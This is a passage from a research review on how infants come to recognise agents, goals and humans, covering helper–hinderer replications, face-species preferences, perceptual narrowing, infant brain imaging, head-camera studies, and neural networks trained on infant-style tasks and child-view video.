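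The result depended on the box having a choice between two objects. When the box had only one object to approach and a second appeared later, infants showed no surprise if the box went to the new one. This suggests they were working out what the box preferred, since approaching the only object available is weak evidence of a preference. Infants who had merely connected the box with the first object should have been surprised.

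Biro and Leslie proposed in 2007 that infants begin with a sensitivity to a few general cues that a movement is aimed at a goal, and learn other cues that tend to occur with them. They called this process cue-based bootstrapping. The general cues include starting to move without a push, varying the path while reaching the same end, and having a visible effect on the target. In their experiments, infants treated even a rod's movements as aimed at an object when the rod showed enough of these cues. Woodward's rod had touched a toy in the same way each time, which may be why infants did not treat its movements as aimed at the toy.

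A baby could learn to expect goals from hands by noticing that a hand starts moving by itself, approaches a cup from different directions and lifts it. After many such events, the baby would treat the look of a hand as a cue too, and expect a goal even when the hand makes a single plain movement. The baby would then see goals more quickly in hands than in claws, without having been born with any special interest in hands. A baby raised among machines that picked things up might learn the same about claws.

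No single cue seems to be essential. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* collects several findings, many of them from control conditions, in which starting to move was neither enough nor necessary for infants to see a goal. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) also argues against theories in which infants rely on such cues. He proposes that infants compare the action with its outcome and the obstacles in the way, and that anything that acts efficiently can count as having a goal. The cue-based account and Csibra's are hard to separate because varying a path to suit the obstacles is both a cue and an efficient way to act.

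Infants can also identify something as an agent by its reactions to others. Beier and Carey (2013) distinguish between objects that react to the infant and objects that the infant sees reacting to someone else. Infants seem to treat the first kind as agents based on the timing of the reactions alone, but their judgement of the second kind depended on the context.

### One shape chasing another

Chasing combines several of these cues and involves two agents with different goals. In 2013 Frankenhuis and colleagues showed 192 infants, aged four or ten months, animated discs that chased one another beside discs that moved like billiard balls. The infants strongly preferred to watch the chase.

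The team then tested three properties of the chase separately. Infants were drawn to discs that accelerated and, less strongly, to discs that homed in on one another, but not to discs that turned sharply. The complete chase did not attract more attention than its parts combined, as it should have if infants had recognised it as a whole, and acceleration alone attracted almost as much. This is evidence that four- and ten-month-olds are drawn to some features of chasing, but it doesn't show that they understand the pursuer's goal.

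Older infants may understand more. Wagner (2018), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, showed infants a small red ball that slipped through a gap in a barrier, chased by a blue ball that was too big for the gap and had to swerve around the barrier. Both then disappeared from view. Wagner concludes that twelve-month-olds form expectations about how such an event is likely to end. Lunghi and Di Giorgio also mention that infants of five and twelve months look more at the chaser than at the agent it chases.

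Infants do not treat everything that moves by itself as an animal. Five-month-olds accepted that a box they had seen move by itself could reverse direction or hang in mid-air, but were surprised when a box that had needed a push did the same. Yet *There's something inside* reports that infants are not surprised when a self-propelled box turns out to be hollow, unless it has fur or other animal features, or a person has interacted with it socially. So an infant can treat a box as an agent without expecting it to have the insides of an animal.

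### Helpers and hinderers

An infant who recognises goals could then notice who helps others reach them. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes, which kept trying and failing to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered infants the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Many people took this as evidence that babies have the beginnings of a moral sense.

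Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, noticed that the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, so infants saw the helper together with an entertaining bounce. When they moved the bounce to the hinderer's scenes, infants chose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with new experiments in which infants' preference depended on whether the climber kept looking up the hill, not on the bounce. The upward gaze would help infants see what the climber was trying to do.

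Other laboratories struggled to find the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to find it with a different story, in which a puppet tries to open a box. In the original experiment with that story, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, used the hill again with detailed advice from Hamlin, but only half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

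The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that all run the same infant experiment. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the hill scenario, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

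This is strong evidence against a preference as large as the near-unanimous choices of 2007 suggested, since a preference close to that size would have been obvious with hundreds of infants. It is weaker evidence that infants never care who helps, because it comes from only one scenario, the hill, and one response, reaching for a toy.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tried another scenario over video calls. A bear lost its ball, and one rabbit always gave it back while another always ran off with it. The infants then saw both rabbits for 30 seconds, and 22 of 24 looked more at the helper, for 10.1 seconds on average compared with 6.6 for the hinderer. When one rabbit changed its behaviour on the last of five occasions, the infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit in one analysis, but their share of looking at it was 54%,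 which did not differ reliably from chance. When the inconsistent action came first, the infants showed no sign of a preference.

Woo and colleagues point out that the overall preference still appears in meta-analyses that include the failed replications. But small studies are more likely to be published if they succeed, so a pooled estimate may be too high. The infants in the 2026 study were also slightly older than most of the ManyBabies infants, and they looked instead of reaching. They may have looked only out of curiosity.

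It's also unclear whether infants this young understand helping as adults do. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (2025) found no evidence that twelve-month-olds think of helping as making things better for someone. In a control experiment, 24 infants of the same age clearly expected the character being helped to take a direct route to its goal. So infants may follow what an agent is doing well before they have any view of how others should treat it.

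Claims about early moral judgement need much more caution than claims about early goal attribution. Even if infants do prefer agents that help, the infants in these studies were choosing between wooden shapes or between toy rabbits, so the preference wouldn't show that they value humans in particular.

### Neural networks given the infants' tasks

Any learner that predicted what people do might come to represent their goals without being told to. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, 2021) turned the infant experiments into short videos of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above, to compare infants with machines directly. Each task starts with eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, followed by one in which it does something expected or unexpected.

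In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave six of these tasks to eleven-month-olds and to three neural networks. Of the 58 infants, 47 to 49 took part in each task. The networks had trained on thousands of similar videos, all showing expected behaviour. Two predicted the agent's next movement and one predicted the next video frame. The researchers used each network's largest prediction error as the measure of surprise.

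| Unexpected event | Infants | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| After two objects swap places, the agent goes to the other object | Looked longer (p = 0.049) | One expected the old location, two expected neither |
| The original agent, and not a new one, switches objects | No reliable difference (p = 0.071) | No difference |
| The agent switches objects although it can still reach the old one | No difference (p = 0.891) | The video network was more surprised |
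| An efficient agent keeps taking a detour that it no longer needs | Looked longer (p = 0.008) | More surprised, to a greater degree than infants |
| An agent that has always taken needless detours takes another | No reliable difference (p = 0.119) | No expectation of efficiency |
| The agent fetches a key that it doesn't need | No difference (p = 0.853) | More surprised, but only in some versions |

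Infants passed two of the six tasks, and had also passed both in an earlier experiment with 26 infants. The shapes had no eyes or limbs, and few infants have probably watched anything like them from above, so the results are good evidence that infants apply ideas about goals to things that look nothing like people.

Stojnić and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient. Infants did not look reliably longer when that agent took another detour, and the researchers infer the expectation from the lack of a clear difference between this task and the one with an efficient agent.

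The networks differed from infants most clearly in the first task. A network that predicts the agent will return to the same spot has learned where the agent goes but not what its goal is. The networks' successes with the unreachable object and the key seem to have simpler explanations. For example, the video network may have learned only that agents move to objects and that obstacles block them.

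A measure of overall similarity makes the networks look worse than it should. Infants showed little surprise in four of the six tasks, so an imaginary model that was never surprised by anything would have differed from the infants' scores by only 0.143, while the networks differed by between 0.297 and 0.492.

Other designs did better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program that assumes each agent has preferences and some degree of efficiency, then estimates both from the first eight videos. It was nearly perfect on most of the benchmark. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a video transformer, a more powerful type of network, without those built-in assumptions. It matched the infants more closely than the earlier networks had, but it tended to rely on peculiarities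 of its training videos.

These networks were small and trained only on a grid world, so their failures are weak evidence about what today's much larger models could learn. Recent tests of infant-like abilities in such models have mostly covered other skills. *BabyVision* (2026), for instance, found that models trained on images and text lagged well behind people on 388 questions about basic visual abilities, but the questions did not test whether the models understood agents.

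The benchmark also doesn't show that infants have a built-in concept of an agent. By eleven months, they had seen people reach for things such as cups and nappies thousands of times. The Bayesian program shows that a concept of goals is enough to solve most of the tasks, but the infants could have learned theirs by watching people.

### Agents that are not human

Infants' category "agent" is wider than "human". By the end of their first year, it can include a hand, a box, a circle and a faceless shape seen from above. But "human" also covers people who are asleep and doing nothing that reveals a goal, so it is not simply a smaller category inside "agent".

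It is less certain whether infants' category of people or their broader category of agents comes first. Infants get most of their early practice at interpreting actions from human hands, and by six months they interpret a bare hand's reach more readily than a claw's movement. But three-month-olds can apparently attribute a goal to a box, which suggests that they don't start with a concept of human action and later extend it to other things.

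If learners find "agent" first, this supports the idea that agents are a natural abstraction more than it supports the same claim about humans. A learner that knows an agent's goal can predict what the agent will do when an obstacle appears or the thing it wants moves. This works for a dog or a robot as well as for a person, so a learner has no reason to separate humans from other agents until some further difference helps with prediction. Such differences are easy to find in a house where people are the only agents that talk, open doors and prepare food. A learner that mostly watched foxes and rabbits would have little use for the category "human", but it would still need to know which animal was chasing the other.

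Being able to detect agents also doesn't give a learner a reason to value them. A fox, for example, is better at catching a rabbit if it can tell where the rabbit is heading.

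## When infants separate humans from other animals

Newborns turn towards almost anything that looks enough like a face, and one-year-olds can interpret a moving circle as having a goal. So to find out when infants begin to treat humans as a separate group, experimenters have to show them both humans and something similar. They usually choose other primates, because monkeys also have two eyes above a mouth, move by themselves and reach for things they want.

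### Human faces beside monkey faces

Experiments on newborns have produced conflicting results. Heron-Delaney and colleagues report in *Infants' knowledge of their own species* (2011) that newborns preferred human faces to the faces of other primates. Di Giorgio, Leo and Simion report in *Is the face-perception system human-specific at birth?* (2012) that newborns showed no preference between a human face and a monkey face, though they could tell the two apart. These newborns also preferred an upright monkey face to an upside-down one, as newborns do with human faces.

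Di Giorgio and colleagues had matched the human and monkey faces for features, layout and basic visual properties such as contrast. Matching makes for a better test of whether newborns recognise their own kind, but it could also remove the cues they normally use to pick out a human face. One possible cue is the contrast between the white of the eye and the iris, which human eyes have and monkey eyes lack. Simion and Di Giorgio describe a later experiment in which newborns saw two versions of the same monkey face, one with its own eyes and one with human eyes. The newborns showed no preference for the human eyes.

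Heron-Delaney's newborns did not prefer a human to another primate even when the pictures included the body as well as the head. Newborns see little fine detail, so the faces may have been harder to make out in these pictures. But a baby born with an idea of what a whole human looks like should have had more information to use.

The preference is much clearer by three and a half months. Infants of that age and six-month-olds looked longer at a human than at a monkey or gorilla, whether they saw the head, the body or both. A built-in tendency to look at face-like patterns can't explain why they preferred the human body when no heads were shown. Heron-Delaney and colleagues suggest that infants learn about the human body from the people around them in their first few months.

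As with the dot walkers, something built in might instead have matured after birth, but other preferences that appear at about this age are hard to explain that way. Simion and Di Giorgio report that newborns have no preference between faces of their own and other ethnic groups, but that infants a few months older do. *Plasticity of Face Processing in Infancy* (Pascalis, Scott and colleagues, 2005) cites a study in which three-month-olds preferred women's faces to men's, unless their fathers were their main carers, in which case they preferred men's. Evolution can't have matched those babies' preferences in advance to the parent who would look after them. Infants probably come to prefer faces like the ones they see most, and nearly all of those are human.

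Infants also respond differently to people than to things that only look like people. *Early Attention to Animacy* reports that nine-week-olds smile and vocalise more at a person than at a doll, even when researchers control for familiarity. But a person usually reacts when a baby smiles, so the baby may be responding to the reaction.

Other primates also look more at their own kind. Gonçalves, Hattori and Adachi (2022), in *Staring death in the face*, showed seven adult chimpanzees the faces of a chimpanzee, a cat, a dog and a rat together on a screen for six seconds. When the faces looked straight ahead, the chimpanzees spent about 2.2 seconds on the chimpanzee and between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds on each of the others. They also looked longest at the chimpanzee when the pictures showed skulls, so the preference doesn't require an animal that looks alive. These chimpanzees had lived with other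 chimpanzees and knew the other three species much less well, so experience could explain the result. The faces of their human caretakers would have been a better comparison, because the chimpanzees saw them regularly.

*Preference for facial averageness* describes own-species preferences in infant macaques raised only with others of the same age, but these infants still saw monkey faces every day. Sugita's monkeys, which had at first seen no faces, came to prefer the faces of whichever species they saw first, human or monkey. Own-species preference in monkeys therefore seems to depend heavily on which faces they see, although they could also have a weaker bias towards their own kind.

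### Where the category ends

An infant who looks longer at a human than at a gorilla can tell them apart, but she may not group humans together. Habituation tests are better evidence of how infants group things, and they suggest that the youngest infants form very broad categories. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, a review, describes an experiment by Quinn and Johnson in which two-month-olds saw pictures of different cats. Afterwards they showed no reliable preference between a new cat and a rabbit, an elephant or a dog. Other two-month-olds saw pictures of various mammals and then looked more at furniture than at a mammal they hadn't seen before. They had apparently formed a category that included mammals in general but not furniture, although infants of the same age did not separate cats from dogs.

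Young infants' category of humans seems similarly broad. In 1998 Quinn and Eimas reported that three- and four-month-olds who had got used to pictures of people treated other animals as members of the same category. Yet infants of about this age already preferred humans to gorillas in Heron-Delaney's study. Infants may therefore pay special attention to humans before they have a category that contains only humans.

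It is unclear why the category was so broad. Infants know people better than any other animal, so they may understand other animals by their resemblance to people, much as someone who had known only dogs might see a wolf as a kind of dog. Aslin's objection to habituation tests suggests another explanation. If the pictures of people varied a lot in posture and clothing, an animal may not have looked different enough to revive the infants' interest, and the breadth of the category would depend partly on which photographs the experimenters chose.

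By nine months, infants separate human faces from those of other apes. *Rapid Categorization of Human and Ape Faces in 9-Month-Old Infants* reports two experiments in which infants saw a rapid stream of faces from one group, with a face from the other group appearing at regular intervals. Much as in Buiatti's test of newborns, the researchers looked for electrical brain activity that matched the rhythm of the occasional faces. They found it for upright faces, even though each face appeared for less than 170 milliseconds, long enough for only one glance. The second experiment, which used more closely matched pictures, gave the same result.

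The response was stronger when an ape appeared among humans than when a human appeared among apes. This fits the idea that nine-month-olds have a fairly narrow category of human faces, from which an ape stands out, and a looser category of ape faces. Quinn and Eimas, by contrast, found that animals did not stand out after a series of people. The category may have narrowed between about four and nine months as infants saw more people. But the studies used very different methods, and one showed only faces while the other showed whole bodies, so comparing them can't show when this happened.

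### Telling one monkey from another

As infants learn to separate humans from other animals, they seem to get worse at telling individual animals apart. Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson (2002), in *Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?*, tested six-month-olds, nine-month-olds and adults. Each person saw one face for a while and then saw it again beside a new face of the same species. Anyone who looks longer at the new face must have told the two apart. All three groups looked longer at new human faces, but only the six-month-olds did so with monkey faces.

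Psychologists call this kind of loss perceptual narrowing, and it also happens with speech. Between about six and ten months, infants get better at hearing the distinctions that matter in their own language and worse at hearing those that matter only in other languages. According to Bower's *Baby Facial* (2002), Pascalis's group thinks that daily exposure to people teaches infants which features distinguish human faces, so that by nine months they miss subtle differences between the faces of other animals.

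To test the effect of experience, Pascalis and colleagues gave the parents of 18 six-month-olds a picture book of six Barbary macaques, each with a name. The parents showed it to their babies for a minute or two every day for two weeks, then less often until the babies were nine months old. In the final test, the babies saw monkeys that had not been in the book. They spent 55.8% of their looking time on the new monkey, about the same as the 56.2% they had spent before training. Thirteen nine-month-olds who had never seen the book spent 49.8%.

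A few minutes a week with a picture book may therefore be enough to preserve the ability. However, the researchers compared each group with an even split rather than with the other group, which weakens the evidence. With groups this small, the difference between 55.8% and 49.8% could be partly due to chance.

A later experiment suggests that the babies needed more from the book than pictures of monkeys. *The Origin of Biases in Face Perception* reports that infants who learned an individual name for each of six monkeys could still tell monkeys apart after three months. Infants who heard every picture called "monkey" got worse at it, as did those who saw the pictures without labels. The individual names probably encouraged infants to look for what made each monkey different. Parents give babies similar encouragement with people when they call someone "Grandma" rather than "a human".

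Infants' responses to sounds narrow with age too. Pacific Standard's *Infants Learn Better When Listening to Human Speech—or Lemurs* describes Danielle Perszyk and Sandra Waxman's research on how hearing speech helps infants learn categories such as "fish" and "dinosaur". Until about five or six months, lemur calls also help. A built-in preference for human speech alone would not explain this. The article attributes the later advantage of speech to babies hearing people much more than lemurs.

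Losing the ability to tell monkeys apart is different from acquiring the category "human". Someone who can't tell one swan from another can still tell a swan from a duck, and nine-month-olds still respond differently to apes and humans. Narrowing shows that infants become experts at telling individual humans apart, which might happen to a baby who knew some familiar faces but had no concept of humans as a group. Narrowing can also be reversed long after infancy. Pascalis and colleagues cite a study of Korean adults whom French families had adopted between the ages of three and nine. Most people are better at telling apart faces from their own ethnic group, but the adoptees performed like people born in France.

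### Counting what goes behind a screen

If infants have a category of humans, they might use it to work out how many things are present. An adult who sees a dog walk behind a wall and a woman walk out from the other side concludes that the dog is still behind the wall. The adult has to assume that a dog can't turn into a woman. Philosophers and psychologists call concepts like "dog" and "woman" sortals, because these concepts determine what counts as one thing and what counts as the same thing at a later time.

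Xu and Carey tested for such concepts in *Infants' metaphysics* (1996). An infant watches a toy duck, for example, come out from one side of a screen and go back behind it. Then a ball does the same on the other side. The infant never sees the two together. The screen then drops to reveal either two objects or one. An infant who has worked out that there were two should look longer when she sees only one.

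Xu and colleagues (2004) recount that twelve-month-olds looked longer at the single object, but ten-month-olds did not. Several laboratories have replicated the younger infants' failure, and the ability also appeared at around twelve months when infants reached into a box for hidden objects. Xu and Carey proposed that young infants have only one sortal, "physical object", and keep track of objects by where they are and how they move. On this "object first" hypothesis, sortals like "dog" and "car" come later.

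Bonatti and colleagues (2002), in *The Human First Hypothesis*, argued that "human" is an exception. Using a similar procedure, they found that ten-month-olds correctly expected two objects when one looked human and the other didn't, including when the other looked like a dog. The infants failed to expect two when both looked human but had different features. The researchers concluded that infants treat "human" as a basic kind of thing and can use it to count objects before they can use most other differences.

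Six-month-olds can tell human faces apart, so ten-month-olds shown two human-looking objects almost certainly noticed the difference, but they did not conclude that there were two individuals. Their success in the other conditions therefore wasn't just surprise that something they had seen was missing, because two different human faces should have had the same effect. It apparently depended on the two objects belonging to different kinds.

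The human-looking objects had dolls' heads, so the relevant kind may not have been "human". *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender* partly answers this objection by replicating the distinction between human and non-human faces with realistic faces of people from more than one racial group. But it also describes an earlier finding that ten-month-olds expected two objects when one had an upright doll's face and the other an upside-down one. Adults know that someone doing a handstand is still a person. If infants treated the upside-down face as a different kind of thing, their category was closer to "thing with an upright human face" than to "human".

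Whether infants use the category "human" before other broad categories is also uncertain. To establish that they do, researchers would need to show that ten-month-olds fail the task when the objects belong to two other very different kinds, such as a dog and a cup. If the infants succeed, "human" is only one of several broad categories they can use at this age.

Teresa Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon also challenged the object-first hypothesis. They argued that young infants fail the standard task partly because it is demanding, and that they might show knowledge of other differences in an easier task. Bonatti and colleagues reply that the task's difficulty can't explain their own results. This reply is reasonable, since infants faced much the same task with two human-looking objects as with a human-looking object and a dog-like one. But a bigger difference between the objects might make a hard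 task easier, and a human face is probably one of the most striking things an infant could see. Infants might therefore succeed first with "human" because it is the easiest category to use, not because it develops earliest.

Infants can also use behavior to judge how many individuals there are. In *Examining Infants’ Individuation of Others by Sociomoral Disposition*, eleven-month-olds saw one puppet help another and a puppet hinder it. The helper and the hinderer looked identical, but the infants seemed to expect two separate puppets, especially if they saw the hindering first. They may have assumed that an individual who hinders will not go on to help. The infants were using differences between agents that were unrelated to whether the agents were human.

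*Why Not Just Features?*, a 2020 paper, reconsiders the usual interpretation of all these tasks and mentions that nonhuman primates show similar abilities, so an animal can succeed without knowing words for kinds of things. The experiments are decent evidence that ten-month-olds use a category close to "human" when they reason about what is behind a screen, but much weaker evidence that the category is built in, since ten-month-olds have been watching people all their lives.

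### Categories in the brains of awake infants

Infants are hard to scan while awake because they have to lie still and stay interested. O'Doherty and colleagues, whose scans showed a division between animate and inanimate things at two months, projected pictures onto the inside of the scanner, above the infant's head. Each picture doubled in size over three seconds. Besides the two-month-olds, they obtained usable recordings from 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults.

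The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen at many points across the visual parts of the brain, so each picture produced a pattern of higher and lower activity. The researchers compared the patterns for every pair of pictures. If two cats produce similar patterns in a region, and a cat and a fence produce different ones, that region contains information that separates cats from fences. To test for a broader division, the researchers measured how closely the similarities among the measured patterns matched an ideal set, in which all animate things resemble one another and differ from everything else.

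By this measure, the animate/inanimate division became much clearer between two and nine months. The division between large and small inanimate things was weaker at every age, with correlations of 0.09 at two months, 0.30 at nine months and 0.26 in adults. Two-month-olds' brains also distinguished narrower categories, such as cats and birds. Behavioural experiments had suggested that two-month-olds don't separate cats from other mammals, so the brain may contain information that infants can't yet use to decide where to look.

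The researchers deliberately left out human faces because people probably have specialised mechanisms for recognising them. The animate/inanimate division therefore didn't depend on any special response to human faces during the test. "Human" might begin as a region within this broad category, which included even a rubber duck, but the study can't test this because it included no people.

O'Doherty and colleagues compared the infants' brains with AlexNet, a neural network that processes a picture in layers, from simple features in the early layers to complex ones in the deep layers. The parts of the infants' brains that respond to whole objects matched the deep layers best, as in adults. Some layers of a version trained without labels matched infants' brains better than they matched adults' brains.

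An infant's patterns at two and nine months were no more alike than those of different infants, so the early patterns seem to reflect something most babies share rather than lasting individual differences. This could be built-in structure or similar early experience, and the match with AlexNet doesn't show which.

### Faces, bodies and people who interact

*Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) describes brain scans of human infants aged four to six months. The regions that respond selectively to faces in adults responded more in these infants to films of faces than to films of natural scenes. As in the early scans of infant monkeys, those regions may have been responding to shapes or movement rather than to faces.

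In a stricter comparison, Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) showed infants aged two to nine months faces, bodies, objects and scenes. They found separate brain regions that responded selectively to faces, bodies and scenes, in roughly the same places as in adults. A general preference for round or moving things is less likely to explain this result. Babies therefore seem to have specialised responses to faces and bodies within months of birth, although by then they have had months of experience with both. The comparison didn't include monkeys' faces or bodies, so these regions may respond to other primates almost as strongly as to humans.

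Infants' brains also respond to how people are arranged. Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026), in *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, showed 20 six-month-olds and 21 ten-month-olds films in which moving dots depicted two people. In some films, the people faced and moved towards each other, as if interacting, and in others they faced and moved away from each other. The researchers measured blood oxygen with sensors on the head that shine near-infrared light through the skull, which lets infants move more than a scanner does.

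Parts of the brain towards the back and sides responded more to the people who faced each other. A control film of one person activated different areas, so the response wasn't simply to human movement. Ten-month-olds also looked longer at the facing pair than at the other pair. But six-month-olds looked equally at both, so a difference in attention probably doesn't explain their brain responses.

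The effect was modest. It reached significance at eight of the 39 measuring points, and even at the strongest of these, the data were less than three times as likely if the infants responded more to the facing pair than if they responded equally to both pairs. The stronger evidence is that neighbouring points showed the effect together, on both sides of the brain, as they did in adults. Mello and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity could draw infants' attention to social interactions and help them learn about human relationships. But every figure in the films was human, so the same parts of the brain might also respond to two dogs running towards each other.

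## Neural networks with no built-in interest in people

Experimenters can't remove a baby's built-in biases to see what it would learn about people without them, but a neural network has no bias towards people unless someone adds one. So researchers can train a network on what babies see and check whether it learns to separate people, faces or hands from everything else.

### What babies have in front of them

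Researchers record a baby's view with a small camera on a hat or headband, which the baby wears at home and on outings. Nicole Sugden and colleagues did this in Toronto with 14 one-month-olds and 16 three-month-olds. According to The Psychologist's *Psychologists use baby-cam to study infants' exposure to faces* (2014), faces took up 25% of the babies' waking time. Women accounted for 70% of this exposure and adults for 81%. Although Toronto has a very diverse population, 96% of the faces matched the baby's own race.

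Infants see faces less often over their first year. *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) analysed one frame every five seconds from about 100 hours of video recorded by 22 infants. The youngest infants had a face in view for about 15 minutes per waking hour, and the oldest, who were nearly a year old, for about 5 minutes. Most of the faces belonged to two or three people. The youngest infants usually saw faces from less than 60 centimetres away, and more than half of the faces showed both eyes.

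Infants see fewer faces as they get older, but other people remain in view. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2017), in *Why are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?*, found some part of another person in 39.6% of frames from 36 infants, and this share did not change with age. Faces appeared in 23.2% of frames for infants up to three months old, but only 8.8% for those over 18 months. Parents of 84 other infants kept half-hourly logs, which showed that somebody else was in the room for at least 95% of the infants' waking moments at every age.

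As infants get older, they see faces less often and hands more often. Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016), in *From faces to hands*, describe this change in 143 hours of video from 34 infants aged one month to two years. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, report that the hands were touching or holding an object in over 85% of the images that included them.

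Some of the decline in faces may be due to the cameras, which covered only 41 degrees from top to bottom. *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* (Nikolov and D'Souza, 2026) used a camera that covered 116 degrees to film 29 children aged 2 to 30 months while they played at home. In the middle third of the picture, faces became much rarer in early infancy and slightly more common after the first year. In the top third, they became more common during the second year and then rarer again. A toddler playing on the floor may often have an adult's face overhead, where the narrower cameras would have missed it.

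Overall, Nikolov and D'Souza's software found faces in 19.6% of frames. The true share was probably higher, since the software had found only 78% of the faces in an earlier check. But adults may face children more during play than at other times, so these figures don't describe a whole day.

### Why babies could learn about faces from what they see

Babies see so many faces that they could plausibly learn about them from exposure alone. Using published figures for how long infants are awake, Jayaraman and colleagues estimate that a three-month-old has seen faces for about 210 of 800 waking hours, and an eleven-month-old for about 620 of 3,100. The faces babies see early on also appear large and resemble one another, so even a baby with blurry vision gets many good examples. A learner that only groups recurring patterns could form the category "face" from this experience, and later the category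 "hand", without being drawn to either.

Frequency is a weaker explanation of why babies find faces special. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that no other single category, such as cups or dogs, is likely to appear as often, but they didn't count other categories. Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, counted objects such as tables, doors, cups and spoons in 87 mealtimes recorded by 14 infants with an average age of nine months. When someone named one of the ten most visible kinds of object during a meal, that kind was in view for an average of six minutes of the meal. Infants of that age see faces for only five or six minutes in an hour. If frequency alone made a category special, nine-month-olds should find some furniture as interesting as faces.

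Head-camera footage is also a biased sample of a baby's surroundings, because the camera points wherever the baby's head points. If Conspec turns newborns towards faces, their footage will contain more faces than footage from a camera that turned at random. A network trained on it would benefit from the newborns' tendency to turn towards faces, even though the network has no such tendency itself.

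Carers also affect what the footage shows. The review *What have we learned about infant visual attention* says that young infants see so many faces largely because carers hold them, since they can't yet move around. Once infants can sit and crawl, they see more of their surroundings and look more at hands and objects. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have worked partly through young infants' dependence on carers. Besides giving babies a preference for faces, evolution could ensure that they learn about faces by making them so helpless that somebody has to lean over them.

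A child can also have a face in view without looking at it. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* (2026) cites studies in which children wearing eye-trackers directed only 2% to 12% of their visual attention at faces. The sessions usually lasted minutes, and the number of toys available affected the results, but the studies suggest that a network trained on whole frames may receive more information about faces than the child took in.

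Training networks on only the part of the picture that a child looked at can show how much the child's own looking contributes to learning. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) compares this with training on the parts that adults looked at, on randomly chosen parts, and on a fixed part of the frame. As the title indicates, the toddlers' gaze helped networks learn about objects. The objects were toys, so the experiment doesn't show how gaze affects learning about people. The same comparison with newborns could show how much their tendency to turn towards faces improves what a general learner gets from their experience.

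### Networks trained on a child's view

The best-known experiments use SAYCam, a collection of nearly 500 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained a separate network on 137 to 221 hours of video from each child.

They cut the video into episodes of just under five minutes and trained each network, without any labels, to identify which episode a frame came from. The angle of a cup changes from second to second, but the child may stay in the same kitchen with the same cup for several minutes. A network that ignores the fast changes and tracks the slow ones should therefore learn something about objects and places.

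To test this, Orhan and colleagues stopped training the network and added a simple classifier that learned from labelled frames in 26 classes, including cats, chairs, hands and feet. A classifier this simple can succeed only if the network already represents the classes quite differently. The classifier did well, sometimes better than one attached to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained on the other two children's video also worked well on the first child's frames.

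The test included very little about people. The labels came from notes on what the child was looking at, and the two most common were "mom" and "book". Orhan and colleagues removed both because they had so many more frames than the other classes that they would have unbalanced the test. In a separate comparison, the network distinguished hands from feet about as well as the ImageNet network did. So it had learned features that separate one body part from another, but the experiment doesn't show whether it grouped a hand, a face and a back together as parts of a person.

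The network also may not have formed the 26 categories by itself. The classifier had labels, so it could find a boundary between cats and chairs that the network had never used. Most of the network's individual features were not specific to one class. The clearest exceptions that Orhan and colleagues illustrate responded to car seats, computers and floors.

In 2024 Orhan and Lake trained more powerful networks on about 200 hours of video from one child. The best did about 70% as well, on average, as a strong network trained on ImageNet, and they learned some broad categories without labels. This fits the finding that networks trained without labels partly match infants' brain responses to animals and objects.

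Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, used moving clips instead of single frames. They divided each four-second clip into small blocks, hid 90% of them and trained a network to fill in the missing pixels. They trained one version on 194 hours of video from a single child and another on 472 hours from all three children. They then gave the networks 10 or 50 labelled examples of each of many actions, such as pouring something until it overflows. The single-child network learned the actions about as well as a network trained on 200 hours of varied YouTube clips.

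Before it had any labelled examples, however, the single-child network showed little sign of grouping clips by action, even for ten simple actions that most two-year-olds can name. Its training had made the categories easier to learn but had not produced them. People performed the actions in these clips, but the network only had to classify the action, which it could have done without separating people from the things they were holding.

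Newer methods haven't always done better. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, trained a newer kind of video network on the same 194 hours. They hid the parts of the image that fall in the blind spots of human eyes or at the edges of vision, which is closer to a child's experience than hiding random blocks. A classifier attached to this network correctly identified 57% of frames from the 26 classes, compared with 73% for networks trained on still images from the same child.

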